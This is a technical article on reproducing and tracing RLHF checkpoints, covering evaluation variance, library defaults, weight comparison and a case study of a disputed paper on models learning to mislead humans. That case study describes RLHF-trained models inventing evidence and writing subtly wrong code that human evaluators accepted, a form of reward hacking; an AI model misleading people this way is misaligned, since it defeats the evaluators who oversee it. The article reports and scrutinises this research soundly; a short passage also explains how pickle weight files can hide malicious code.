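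The reward model learns to score a summary only at its end marker. Its outputs at other positions are almost always negative and aren't valid scores, so the PPO program gives any summary without an end marker a fixed reward of −1. This makes the level of the other scores important. If most finished summaries scored −5, the summarization model would get a higher reward by never producing an end marker. Shifting the scores so that human-written summaries average zero helps to prevent that.

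Another note is to turn off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same answer gets a different probability each time the program calculates it. That makes the KL penalty unreliable and disrupts PPO, which compares the model's probabilities before and after each update.

Huang and colleagues didn't test most of these choices separately, so their results are better evidence that the full set works than that each choice is necessary. They did test reward whitening, an on-off setting that rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. With whitening on, the summaries were shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening changed the overall result mostly by changing the length.

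They also varied the seed. Two of the PPO runs with the smallest model, which has one billion weights, moved very far from the reference model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both got higher rewards even after the penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the output was whole sentences with no spaces between the words. The intended reward and β were the same in the other runs, so a reader could not have identified the failed checkpoints from either setting.

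The largest models did much better, and GPT-3.5 chose the best one's output nearly 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues released their code, checkpoints and logs. They tested OpenAI's finding with a partly new recipe, since they used different base models and a single learning rate, whereas OpenAI had tuned each stage separately.

Hugging Face based its PPO program on this work, and its documentation gives the full command for the demonstration run. The command specifies the SFT model, reward model, dataset and learning rate, but not β or the seed, which default to 0.05 and 42. It also sets the number of examples per GPU but not the number of GPUs. With eight GPUs, each update uses 512 examples, as in the runs of Huang and colleagues, and with one it uses 64.

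The two programs also treat unfinished answers differently. Huang and colleagues' program replaces the score with −1, while Hugging Face's subtracts a penalty from the score only if the user sets one. The description "a penalty of 1 for a missing end marker" could therefore refer to either method.

The default β also depends on the program. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses verl, another training library, with its default of 0.001. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) reports a default of zero in TRL. That survey mainly covers newer methods such as GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a value model. These numbers aren't directly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but they show that a card needs to give more than a library's name and "default settings".

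Even when β is reported, it may not have the effect that the formula suggests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a program that adds a term, weighted by β, comparing the trained model with a reference model. The program treats the reference model's probabilities as constants when it calculates each update, so changing them would not change the update. The paper therefore does not interpret β as pulling the model towards the reference. A reader who saw only "β = 0.01" would probably assume that β had this effect.

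### How much evaluation settings change the score

Most of the recent evidence comes from models trained on problems with checkable answers, not on human preferences. It is still relevant to re-running an evaluation, because many of the studies keep the weights fixed and change only the test.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on mathematics, running each one 20 times with different sampling seeds. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. The test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8.

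One model's score also varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds. They describe the effect of switching evaluation software as generally small, at one or two points, but they compared only two models. One scored 26.6% with both programs, and the other fell from 22.2% to 17.7%. Leaving out the model's expected input format lowered scores, as did a short limit on answer length, which cut off some answers.

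Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10–15% from reinforcement learning on several tests. In the retest on AIME 2024, the starting model scored 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the three Open-RS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement for Open-RS, but they did confirm some other gains. DeepScaleR, which had the same starting model, scored 37.0% and improved across the tests. Oat-Zero raised a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from 64.3% to 79.4% on a 500-question test.

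The scoring rule can affect a result as much as the model does. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a case in which the same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one group's code and 48.8 with another's. Masters and colleagues also changed only the reporting rule for stored outputs from several benchmarks, and scores moved by as much as 20.9 points. None of the 50 popular code repositories they audited showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. An author who still has the model's original outputs can therefore help a great deal by sharing them, because others can then rescore them without running the model.

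RLHF evaluations often use another language model as the judge, so a researcher repeating a run has to match the judge too. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare each summary with a human-written one, showing the two in random order. Hugging Face used GPT-4o mini for its demonstration, so a difference between the two projects' win rates doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between their models.

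A small test can also rank models differently from a larger one. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about reinforcement learning on a few GPUs, describes a 36-example evaluation whose ranking of models changed when Verma expanded it to 500 examples. In one of the book's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a log that shows only a rising reward is weak evidence that a checkpoint is good.

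### Software versions and training seeds

Re-training introduces further variation, partly because training libraries change. Pan went through the history of seven open-source training libraries and found 426 occasions when a developer added or removed an option for a training method or changed its default. Many of these wouldn't affect an existing script, but some would. In August 2025, TRL changed its default to averaging the training signal over tokens, which gives long answers more influence than averaging over answers does. Someone who relied on the old default and then upgraded would train with a different calculation.

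Software that seems secondary can also affect a run. Masters and colleagues cite a user report of reward curves that diverged, with the same seed, between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, a program that generates the model's answers during training. In another case, which six users reproduced, verl's training code inserted empty reasoning sections that its generation code had never produced, so the model was trained on a slightly different conversation from the one it had generated. Someone repeating either run would need to know the version of the generation program, which a card that lists only the training library would omit.

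Changing the training seed often makes little difference. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs from the same SFT checkpoint had success rates of 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), three runs of an existing method averaged between 84.18% and 84.79% across 14 tests. *WinDOM* (2026), which used TRL to train a model to find items on a computer screen, found differences of 0.4 to 0.9 points. Its seed controlled which 8,000 prompts were selected, their order and the sampling of answers. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found that three nearly identical runs agreed, and evaluated one checkpoint twice to separate test noise from training noise.

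Other studies found more variation. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a language model, most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points, but one was 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the starting weights of the LoRA adapter and the order of the data, and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

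Differences of this size can reverse a conclusion. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with ordinary GRPO on AIME problems. With seed 42, used in the main experiment, the new method scored 8.6% on first attempts and GRPO scored 7.6%. With the other two seeds, GRPO was ahead by 0.1 and 0.5 points. When each model had 256 attempts per problem, the new method led with all three seeds. Someone who tested only the seed-42 checkpoints, even carefully, would get the wrong impression of first-attempt performance.

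The runs with small differences usually shared a starting checkpoint and had rewards that a program could check. A full RLHF re-run may also involve training a new SFT model and a new reward model, each with its own variation, and a learned reward allows failures like the two runs that produced text without spaces. So the number of runs, including the failed ones, is more useful to know than the seed. The same seed won't necessarily reproduce a run on different hardware or software, but the results of several runs show how close a new one should come.

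### Starting with only the checkpoint

A researcher who has only the checkpoint can do a fair amount before contacting its owner. This order puts the cheap steps first:

1. **Save the evidence.** Keep a copy of the repository at its exact revision, along with the card, the upload messages and any linked log. Check whether the files include saved training settings.
2. **Get the model running properly.** Try the likely input format and allow plenty of room for the answer. Check whether the model ends its answers by itself. A model with the wrong format can look like a failed experiment.
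3. **Test it against its likely starting model.** Use the same questions, computer and settings for both, and keep all the outputs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. If the two models are indistinguishable, the checkpoint may be an early save or the product of a dummy reward, and there may be no effect to repeat.
4. **Look at what became more likely.** Compare the two models' probabilities for several answers to the same prompt. Use the results to rank those answers, not to estimate the reward or β.
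5. **Fill in what public records can settle.** An exact library version may give the default β, for example, although the owner could have changed it. Keep guesses separate from recorded facts.

If the starting model, the reward model or the preference data is still unknown after these steps, it is time to stop and write to the author. Further tests on the weights can't identify the reward, and trying out combinations of reward and β takes a lot of compute. Lambert's RLHF Book says that single experimental runs in recent research on large-scale reinforcement learning use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. A one-billion-weight model takes far less compute to train, but a close match wouldn't show that the researcher had found the original recipe, because different recipes can produce the same model.

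A short message with specific questions is easier to answer than a request for "the details":

- Which models did you use as the starting point, the reference and the reward model, and are they still available?
- Which version of the preference data and which prompts did you use?
- What was β, and did you change any other defaults?
- Is this the last save, and how many other runs did you try?
- Do you still have the log or any of the model's test outputs?

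If the author doesn't reply or no longer has the records, the researcher can still test the claim with a new recipe. The write-up should say that the recipe is new, because the original run may have produced the effect even if the new one doesn't.

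## A disputed RLHF result whose training settings were not reported

Missing settings can also change what a finding means. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers correct more often. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In 2026, ICLR published Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which traced much of the effect to how little text the models saw during training. The original paper had not mentioned those limits, and the two groups still disagree about how much they matter.

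### The original study

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. People can often spot it easily because the output looks bad. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it could also mislead people. A reward model may learn human weaknesses, such as a liking for confident arguments, and a model trained to score well on it might also become more persuasive to people. Earlier researchers had deliberately made models misbehave, using special prompts, training examples or rewards. Wen and colleagues wanted to show the problem arising from "standard, innocuous practices".

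The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the second, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

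Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for question answering and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, using SFT and then PPO. They tried two reward models for question answering. One was task-specific and trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. The other was general and trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors enter prompts and compare two chatbots' answers.

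For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated their evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. The rule agreed with human evaluators (correlation 0.59) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.63).

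For the main results, 35 people hired through a freelancing site judged the answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The freelancers had the passage on screen and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The freelancers judged both models on 250 questions, and the students judged both on 250 problems.

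| Setting | Rise in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. The last column is the most direct evidence of misleading behaviour, because it covers only questions and problems that both models got wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 41 of every 100 wrong answers before RLHF and 65 after. Their overall error rate in that setting rose to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing.

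The evaluators' comments suggested why. Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the SFT model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and it sometimes switched which answer it was defending. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the false evidence more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator thought of. In one case, the evaluators found the fault only in the earlier model's program, although it passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and the RLHF model's program passed 26.8%.

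Wen and colleagues also ran a sensible check by training models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. They concluded that their RLHF program worked and that the flawed rewards had caused the misleading behaviour. But a training program can work as written and still give the model too little text, and this check doesn't rule that out.

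### From a lopsided checkpoint to the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to extend the study by using AI feedback instead of human feedback, not to challenge its result. The project began during Fluri's 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. They first re-ran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model and reproduced the published pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

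They also found that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the questions, and further runs showed the same pattern. The SFT checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released with their code answered "B" in 88.5% of cases when they tested it, so much of the imbalance existed before PPO began. Wen and colleagues had not known about it.

An accuracy score can easily hide this kind of fault. If the correct answers are evenly split between the two letters, a model that always answers "B" is right half the time. The original model's accuracy on the two-option test was about 52% before PPO and 50% after, so it was close to chance both times.

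Because the answers were strange, Chandna and colleagues read the training code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can handle at most 4,096 tokens, but the code's limit was 8.5 times smaller than the model's.

To see what the cuts removed, the researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question unambiguously. In about 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that it did not. This is an estimate by another model, but GPT-4o could evidently do the task, since it chose the correct answer at least 92% of the time when it had the full story. Because the standard was strict, some of the stories that failed may still have contained a useful hint.

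The reward model had even less information. During PPO, the code gave it the question, the two options and the model's response, but none of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the story. With these inputs, a reward model can score how plausible an argument sounds but can't check whether a quotation is real. The model in training usually couldn't work out the answer, and it could make up evidence without a penalty from the reward model.

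The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30–35% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, but they did not test this with a new training run.

Chandna and colleagues couldn't check the SFT stage for programming because the released code did not include it, so they had to write their own version of the SFT program from the original authors' general description. They couldn't tell whether the original program had cut short the sample solutions that were longer than 384 tokens. The model might have learned to write incomplete programs if it had, or programs that later ran into the limit if it had not.

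### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues next gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2's context window was too short for this, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can handle 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, whereas the original model had to give its answer first and then defend it. The new prompts also describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, which would help a reward model to recognise invented evidence.

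With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The reward rose too, so the model was now improving on the real task as well as on its score. Its answers also became fairly evenly split between A and B.

Each run with full stories took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU-hours. Chandna and colleagues could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the hardware, so they had to choose which tests to run. In one important comparison, they kept the new model and prompts but restored both cuts, so the model saw a shortened story and the reward model saw no story.

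| Run | Model | Story seen by the model | Story seen by the reward model | Order of response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama-2-7B | First 482 tokens | None | Answer first | About 52% → 50% |
| Corrected | Llama-3.1-8B | All | All | Reasoning first | 49% → 72% |
| Cuts restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Shortened | None | Reasoning first | Little better than chance |

The last two rows are good evidence that the cuts prevented the model from learning the task, but much weaker evidence that they caused the reward hacking. When the cuts came back, accuracy dropped but the reward hacking did not return. Something else that changed between the first and third rows must have mattered. It could be the model, the prompts, or perhaps the training settings, since Chandna and colleagues also had to retune the learning rate and the KL penalty.

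They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, and argue that the original result looks fragile either way. That seems fair. But in their summary they also attribute the reward hacking in the original training runs entirely to the missing text, which this comparison does not support.

Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking as present when the reward rose and accuracy fell, but a model already close to chance has little accuracy to lose. The original claim required only that people approve of more answers while correctness stayed much the same. If the reward rose in the third run while accuracy stayed near 50%, that model could still have become more persuasive.

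Only human evaluators could settle this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They re-ran only one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, which is reasonable because it never received the story, but they did not do a corrected run to confirm it.

The original human results therefore still hold for those particular checkpoints. People did accept more of the models' wrong answers after RLHF. It is unclear whether this would also happen in a run where the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often standard RLHF produces it.

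### The original authors' reply

The original authors stand by their claim. They replied that shortening the input is common in popular RLHF software, including the library they used. A leading laboratory may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many companies may not. On this view, a model trained on shortened stories is a realistic example of what can go wrong.

They defended withholding the story from the reward model as a deliberate choice. People with limited time can't check a long text against every answer, so a reward model without the text imitates the supervision a developer might really get. They pointed to earlier studies in which human judges also had to assess arguments about passages they couldn't read.

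This is partly right, since few people could read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the evaluators in the human study couldn't check everything either. But they had the passage on screen and could look for a quotation, which the reward model could not. The comparison with earlier studies is also imperfect because, according to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in one of the main studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a second debater arguing the opposite side.

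In the third part of the reply, on intent, the original authors described their work as a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. They had meant the reward to be flawed, but had not asked the model to deceive anyone, shown it examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. They argued that almost any reward based on human preferences can be exploited, and that using one doesn't amount to causing the misbehaviour on purpose. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

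This is a reasonable account of what they intended, but it doesn't fit well with how they presented the study. The paper contrasts its approach with earlier work that used rewards designed to be exploited, and describes its own training as standard. Most readers would assume that standard training lets the model see the text it has to answer questions about. The finding that a model trained without that text can mislead people is still interesting, but it is narrower.

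The broader reading has persisted. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026), a study of invented references, describes the original work as the closest earlier result and as a case of models learning to mislead people without being trained to. That passage doesn't mention the re-examination. The original paper also found that a method for detecting deliberately trained deception failed on these models, and Naboulsi uses this finding to decide in advance how to interpret a similar failure.

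### What a few lines on the card would have shown

Wen and colleagues made a fairly open release that included code and checkpoints, without which the problem might never have come to light. The SFT checkpoint was especially useful because it showed that the preference for "B" came before PPO. But readers could not find the cause of that preference in the weights, and the explanation in the code was easy to miss. For programming, the settings file contains 768 and 384, and the program calculates the limit on the problem description from them. A reader would have to follow that calculation and then compare the result with the length of the problems.

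The only hint in the paper is an appendix table that lists the inputs to each stage of training and omits the passage from the entry for the task-specific reward model. But the passage is also missing from the entry for the model trained with PPO, which did receive part of it, so most readers would probably take the omission for shorthand.

The model pages gave less detail. In January 2025, the first author's public question-answering checkpoint, jiaxin-wen's *MisleadLM-QA*, had no model card. The repository held the weights, configuration and tokenizer files, but the page did not specify the training stage or which of the two reward models had been used. The two-sentence card that jiaxin-wen (2024) wrote for *MisleadLM-code* names the base model and links to the paper, which is more than many cards do, but a reader who followed the link would still not have found the length limits.

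Four lines, on the cards or in the paper's appendix, would have been enough:

- **Model input (questions):** the question, two options and the first 482 tokens of the story. Stories average about 5,000 tokens.
- **Reward model input (questions):** the question, the options and the model's response. The reward model does not see the story.
- **Results (questions):** accuracy is about 52% before PPO and 50% after it, where chance is 50%. The SFT checkpoint answers "B" 88.5% of the time.
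- **Length limits (programming):** 384 tokens for the problem and 384 for the program.

Most of this was already in the code or the results and would have taken a few minutes to write down. The original authors didn't know the share of "B" answers, but counting the letters in saved outputs is quick. If they left out the story to imitate hurried supervision, the second line could also give that reason, and readers could judge how realistic the imitation was.

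Readers could not have learned from these lines how much of the effect on people came from the missing text. One way to find out would be to show evaluators the answers from both Llama 3.1 runs, which were meant to differ only in how much of the story the model and the reward model were given.

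## Tracing where a checkpoint came from

Several of the checks described so far compare a checkpoint with the model it started from, so a researcher who picks the wrong starting model gets the wrong answer. Most cards don't name that model, and some name the wrong one. It makes sense to begin with the files that anyone can read on the Hub in a few minutes, and to download or run models only if the starting model is still unclear.

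| Step | Cost | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name and commit history | Minutes | Upload dates, training steps, earlier versions of files | Owners rename and reuse repositories |
| Configuration and tokenizer files | Minutes | Type of network, dimensions, vocabulary | Unrelated models can share all three |
| Adapter settings | Minutes | Declared base model, rank, layers trained | The declared base may be a local folder or the wrong version |
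| Linked logs, papers and code | Minutes to hours | Settings, data, sometimes the reward | They may describe a different run |
| Comparison of weights | Minutes to hours | Shared ancestry | Merging, pruning and quantisation change the weights |
| Comparison of outputs | Hours, usually on a GPU | Unusually similar behaviour | Models with similar training data also agree |

### Names, histories and settings

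A checkpoint's name is weak evidence of where it came from. RoyRoyRpy's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* differs in name from an official model in Alibaba's Qwen family only by the account name in front, but it contains a 646 MB adapter with a GRPO tag.

The commit history, a dated list of changes to the repository, is more useful. When the page for nileshmalpeddi's *ppo* was saved, the latest of its 126 commits was a few hours old and had the message "Training in progress, step 65500". The card's commit was ten days old and had the message "End of training". The configuration file dated from step 500 of a later run. The card therefore describes an earlier run, and the dataset tag may too, because the Hub takes it from the card's header.

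The history also preserves text that the owner has since removed. Xordas's *Rename config.json to adapters_config.json* deleted a line giving the model type as "qwen2", but anyone can still read that line in the record of the change. If the owner copies the files to a new repository, the new repository won't contain this record.

The configuration file is more useful for ruling out candidate base models than for confirming one. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a network's width or number of layers, so a mismatch in either usually eliminates a candidate. A match is little evidence of origin, because independently trained models can have the same dimensions, as OpenLLaMA and Meta's Llama do. A matching tokenizer is no more conclusive, because whole families of models share one and developers can copy it.

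An adapter's `adapter_config.json` file normally lists its base model, its rank and the layers it changes. The listed base can still be the wrong model for the use that the adapter's page suggests. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked a random sample of 80 public LoRA adapters. Only 7.5% both declared a base that exactly matched the intended model and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Some of the mismatches were real, but an adapter trained on a re-uploaded copy of the right model could also fail the exact-match test.

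One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 was actually trained on Llama 3. The two models have the same shape, so the adapter loaded and changed the output, but the changes were meaningless. When Aharon and colleagues merged it with other adapters, the merged model's loss on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, grew from 9.2 to 21.7 points.

Training logs can fill many of the remaining gaps. RoyRoyRpy's repository includes a log with a timestamp for 24 February 2025 in its file name. Paper tags need more care because Hugging Face creates them from links in the card, and TRL's automatic cards cite the paper that introduced the training method. A PPO or GRPO tag created this way doesn't mean the checkpoint came from that paper's experiments.

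### Weight files that can run code

Some older repositories store weights in pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild those objects. The instructions can import and call a function. Normally the function reassembles a table of numbers, but an attacker can substitute one that runs a command on the user's computer when the file is loaded. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) cites a 2024 news report about code on Hugging Face that had put backdoors on users' devices.

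The Hub lists the functions and types that a pickle file imports. For bradmin's *ppo_adapter*, it lists three, all standard for saving weights. An unfamiliar import is a reason not to open the file.

Safetensors, the newer format, avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for a computer to run. Each file starts with a header that gives each table's name, shape, number format and position, and the rest is numbers. A researcher can also read the header without downloading the weights.

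If the weights are available only as a pickle file, recent versions of PyTorch offer some protection by loading only plain weights by default, and loading the file on an isolated machine adds more. Safetensors makes only the weight file safe. Some repositories, including nileshmalpeddi's, also contain Python files for an unusual network design, and users should read these before allowing Transformers to run them.

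### What file sizes reveal about one test adapter

arianaazarbal's *hacker_test_seeking_prompt_ppo* is a small PPO test upload with two commits. It has a 40.4 MB adapter, an 11.4 MB tokenizer and a 16.3 kB extra weight file. What follows is inference from the public file listing, not a documented history.

This repository's card is 1.35 kB long. arianaazarbal's *TRL Model* (2025), the card for another repository with "hacker" and "7b" in its name, contains only TRL's older auto-generated text. That text would be about 1.35 kB with this repository's name inserted, so this card probably doesn't describe the run.

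The "7b" makes Qwen2.5-7B a reasonable candidate. Its usual published dimensions are a width of 3,584, 28 layers, a key/value width of 512 and a feed-forward width of 18,944. For a table with *a* inputs and *b* outputs, a LoRA adapter of rank *r* stores *r* × (*a* + *b*) numbers. At rank 1, each layer of Qwen2.5-7B would need:

- **Attention:** 7,168 numbers each for the query and output tables and 4,096 each for the key and value tables, or 22,528 in total.
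- **Feed-forward:** 22,528 numbers for each of three tables, or 67,584 in total.

All seven tables together need 90,112 numbers, exactly four times as many as the attention tables alone. Several different adapters therefore have the same size:

| Rank | Tables trained | Bits per number | Size across 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All seven | 16 | 40,370,176 bytes |
| 4 | All seven | 32 | 40,370,176 bytes |
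| 16 | Attention only | 32 | 40,370,176 bytes |
| 32 | Attention only | 16 | 40,370,176 bytes |

Each of them fits the listed 40.4 MB. Two other uploads support the dimensions indirectly. The adapter in DatPySci's *Qwen-2.5-7B-Simple-RL* is 80.8 MB and RoyRoyRpy's is 646 MB, almost exactly 2 and 16 times the calculated size. Those ratios are expected if all three base models have this shape and the adapters differ in rank or number format.

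The extra file is probably PPO's value head. For a model with a width of 3,584, the value head would hold 3,584 weights and one bias. The file's pickle imports show that it uses 32-bit numbers, so these would take up 14,340 bytes, leaving about 2 kB for file-format overhead. Many other models of about this size have a width of 4,096, and a value head for one of them would need 16,388 bytes before overhead, slightly more than the whole file.

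The tokenizer is consistent with Qwen's large vocabulary, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes share that vocabulary, so the tokenizer can't be used to determine the base model's size. The checkpoint's chat template is 288 bytes, compared with 2.43 kB in DatPySci's repository, so the owner may have used a simpler format. Anyone who runs the model should use the checkpoint's own template instead of Qwen's standard one.

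The evidence points to a model with Qwen2.5-7B's shape, but it doesn't show which version, because the base, Instruct and Coder models have the same dimensions. `adapter_config.json` should list the rank, the tables trained and the declared base model. The safetensors header would confirm the shapes and number format.

None of the listed files would establish what the reward was or what the checkpoint's purpose was. "Hacker test" might mean that the owner rewarded the model for cheating on tests, trained it not to cheat, or was trying out a prompt about hacking.

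### Comparing weights

Two models trained from different random starting points have unrelated weights, even if their dimensions are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier work showing that SFT and RLHF barely change the overall direction of a model's weights, so a full RLHF checkpoint is a good candidate for tracing by weight comparison.

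If a checkpoint and a candidate parent have the same shape, a researcher can subtract one's weights from the other's. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) did this for eight checkpoints named FRPO, whose pages list Qwen3-1.7B as their parent. They differed from that model by 9.5% of the size of its weights, but from Qwen3-1.7B-Base by only 0.09%. Ritch does not call the listings wrong, but a gap a hundred times smaller is strong evidence that the runs started from the base version. Anyone who relied on the listings and compared the checkpoints with Qwen3-1.7B would mostly measure the effects of Alibaba's own post-training.

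Subtraction doesn't work on models with different shapes. Ritch's method, Spanner, instead describes each layer by how it relates the tokens in both vocabularies, then measures the distance between these descriptions, which is 0 for identical models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones. With a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of the unrelated pairs, Spanner recognised 82 of 83 documented parent-child pairs. It missed Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning a much larger model (removing part of its network) and training the rest to imitate larger models.

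Ritch also checked 101 parent labels on the Hub. Two of the models had no detectable relationship to their listed parent, and a handful, including the FRPO runs, were closer to a different model. Comparing 1,000 eight-billion-parameter models with one another would take about 17 hours and $30 of rented computing, plus download time.

Bin Adil and Aamir also reduce the download, with a program that reads the safetensors header and then fetches matching samples of the weights, 100–300 MB from a model of about 15 GB. It found the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. They took the correct answers from developers' documentation, not from the Hub's base-model field, and describe the result as "no errors at this scale".

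A similarity score means little unless the researcher knows how unrelated models score. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so the figure was unusually high. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis went offline, and outsiders could not easily re-run it.

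*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives the comparison a firmer statistical basis. It calculates how often two models with independent random starting points would look at least as similar as the pair being tested. The tests identified every related pair among 21 models, even after long fine-tuning. The exact probabilities depend on assumptions about the network and its training. The paper also offers a separate test for deliberately disguised models.

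Changes made after training can make these methods less reliable. Coarse quantisation can move the weights further than fine-tuning does. A 4-bit copy had a Spanner distance of 0.258 from its original, compared with a median of 0.141 for documented fine-tunes. Bin Adil and Aamir's program can't reliably distinguish a 4-bit copy from a light fine-tune, although it still finds the parent. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from unrelated models without error, but they tested mainly small networks and GPT-2.

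Most merging methods produce roughly a weighted average of the parents, so if a model is 60% A and 40% B, a sample of its weights has roughly the same mix. Bin Adil and Aamir search for the proportions that best reproduce the sample. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the method needs a list of possible parents. When they left the true parent of a related model off the list, the program assigned a proportion of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

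Adapters are harder to trace because they contain none of the base model's weights. Merging the hacker-test adapter into a candidate base model before the comparison would not help, because the result would look like a descendant of whichever candidate the researcher chose. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, compare an unidentified adapter with others trained for the same task on known base models, and choose the base whose adapters are most similar. This worked reliably on CLIP image models. But the researcher usually doesn't know what task an undocumented RLHF adapter was trained for, so there is no obvious way to train the adapters to compare it with.

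### Rebuilding family trees

The distance between two models' weights doesn't show which model came first. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that the number of extreme weights rose during general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning. Their method links the models with the closest weights, uses this pattern to choose the direction of each link, and looks for the tree that fits best overall.

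The main tests used collections of 105 image classifiers, and a link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 94% for fully fine-tuned models and 96–100% for LoRA models. It fell to 79% on a deeper tree of 121 models. On five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the method made one mistake, treating version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two were siblings.

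Using the method requires knowing whether each model had general or specialised training, because the clue points in opposite directions in the two cases. The method also assumes that each model has one parent, which rules out merges. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses another relative to find the root of a family and was right 80–100% of the time, depending on the type of model. But its correct answers came from model cards and repository descriptions, so errors in them could affect the scores.

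### Comparing outputs

If the checkpoint is available only through an online service, or its weights are inconclusive, a researcher can compare the models' outputs. Nikolić and colleagues send the same random prompts to the checkpoint, the candidate parents and a set of unrelated control models, and count how often each model's next token matches the checkpoint's. They accept a parent only if it agrees with the checkpoint significantly more often than every other model does.

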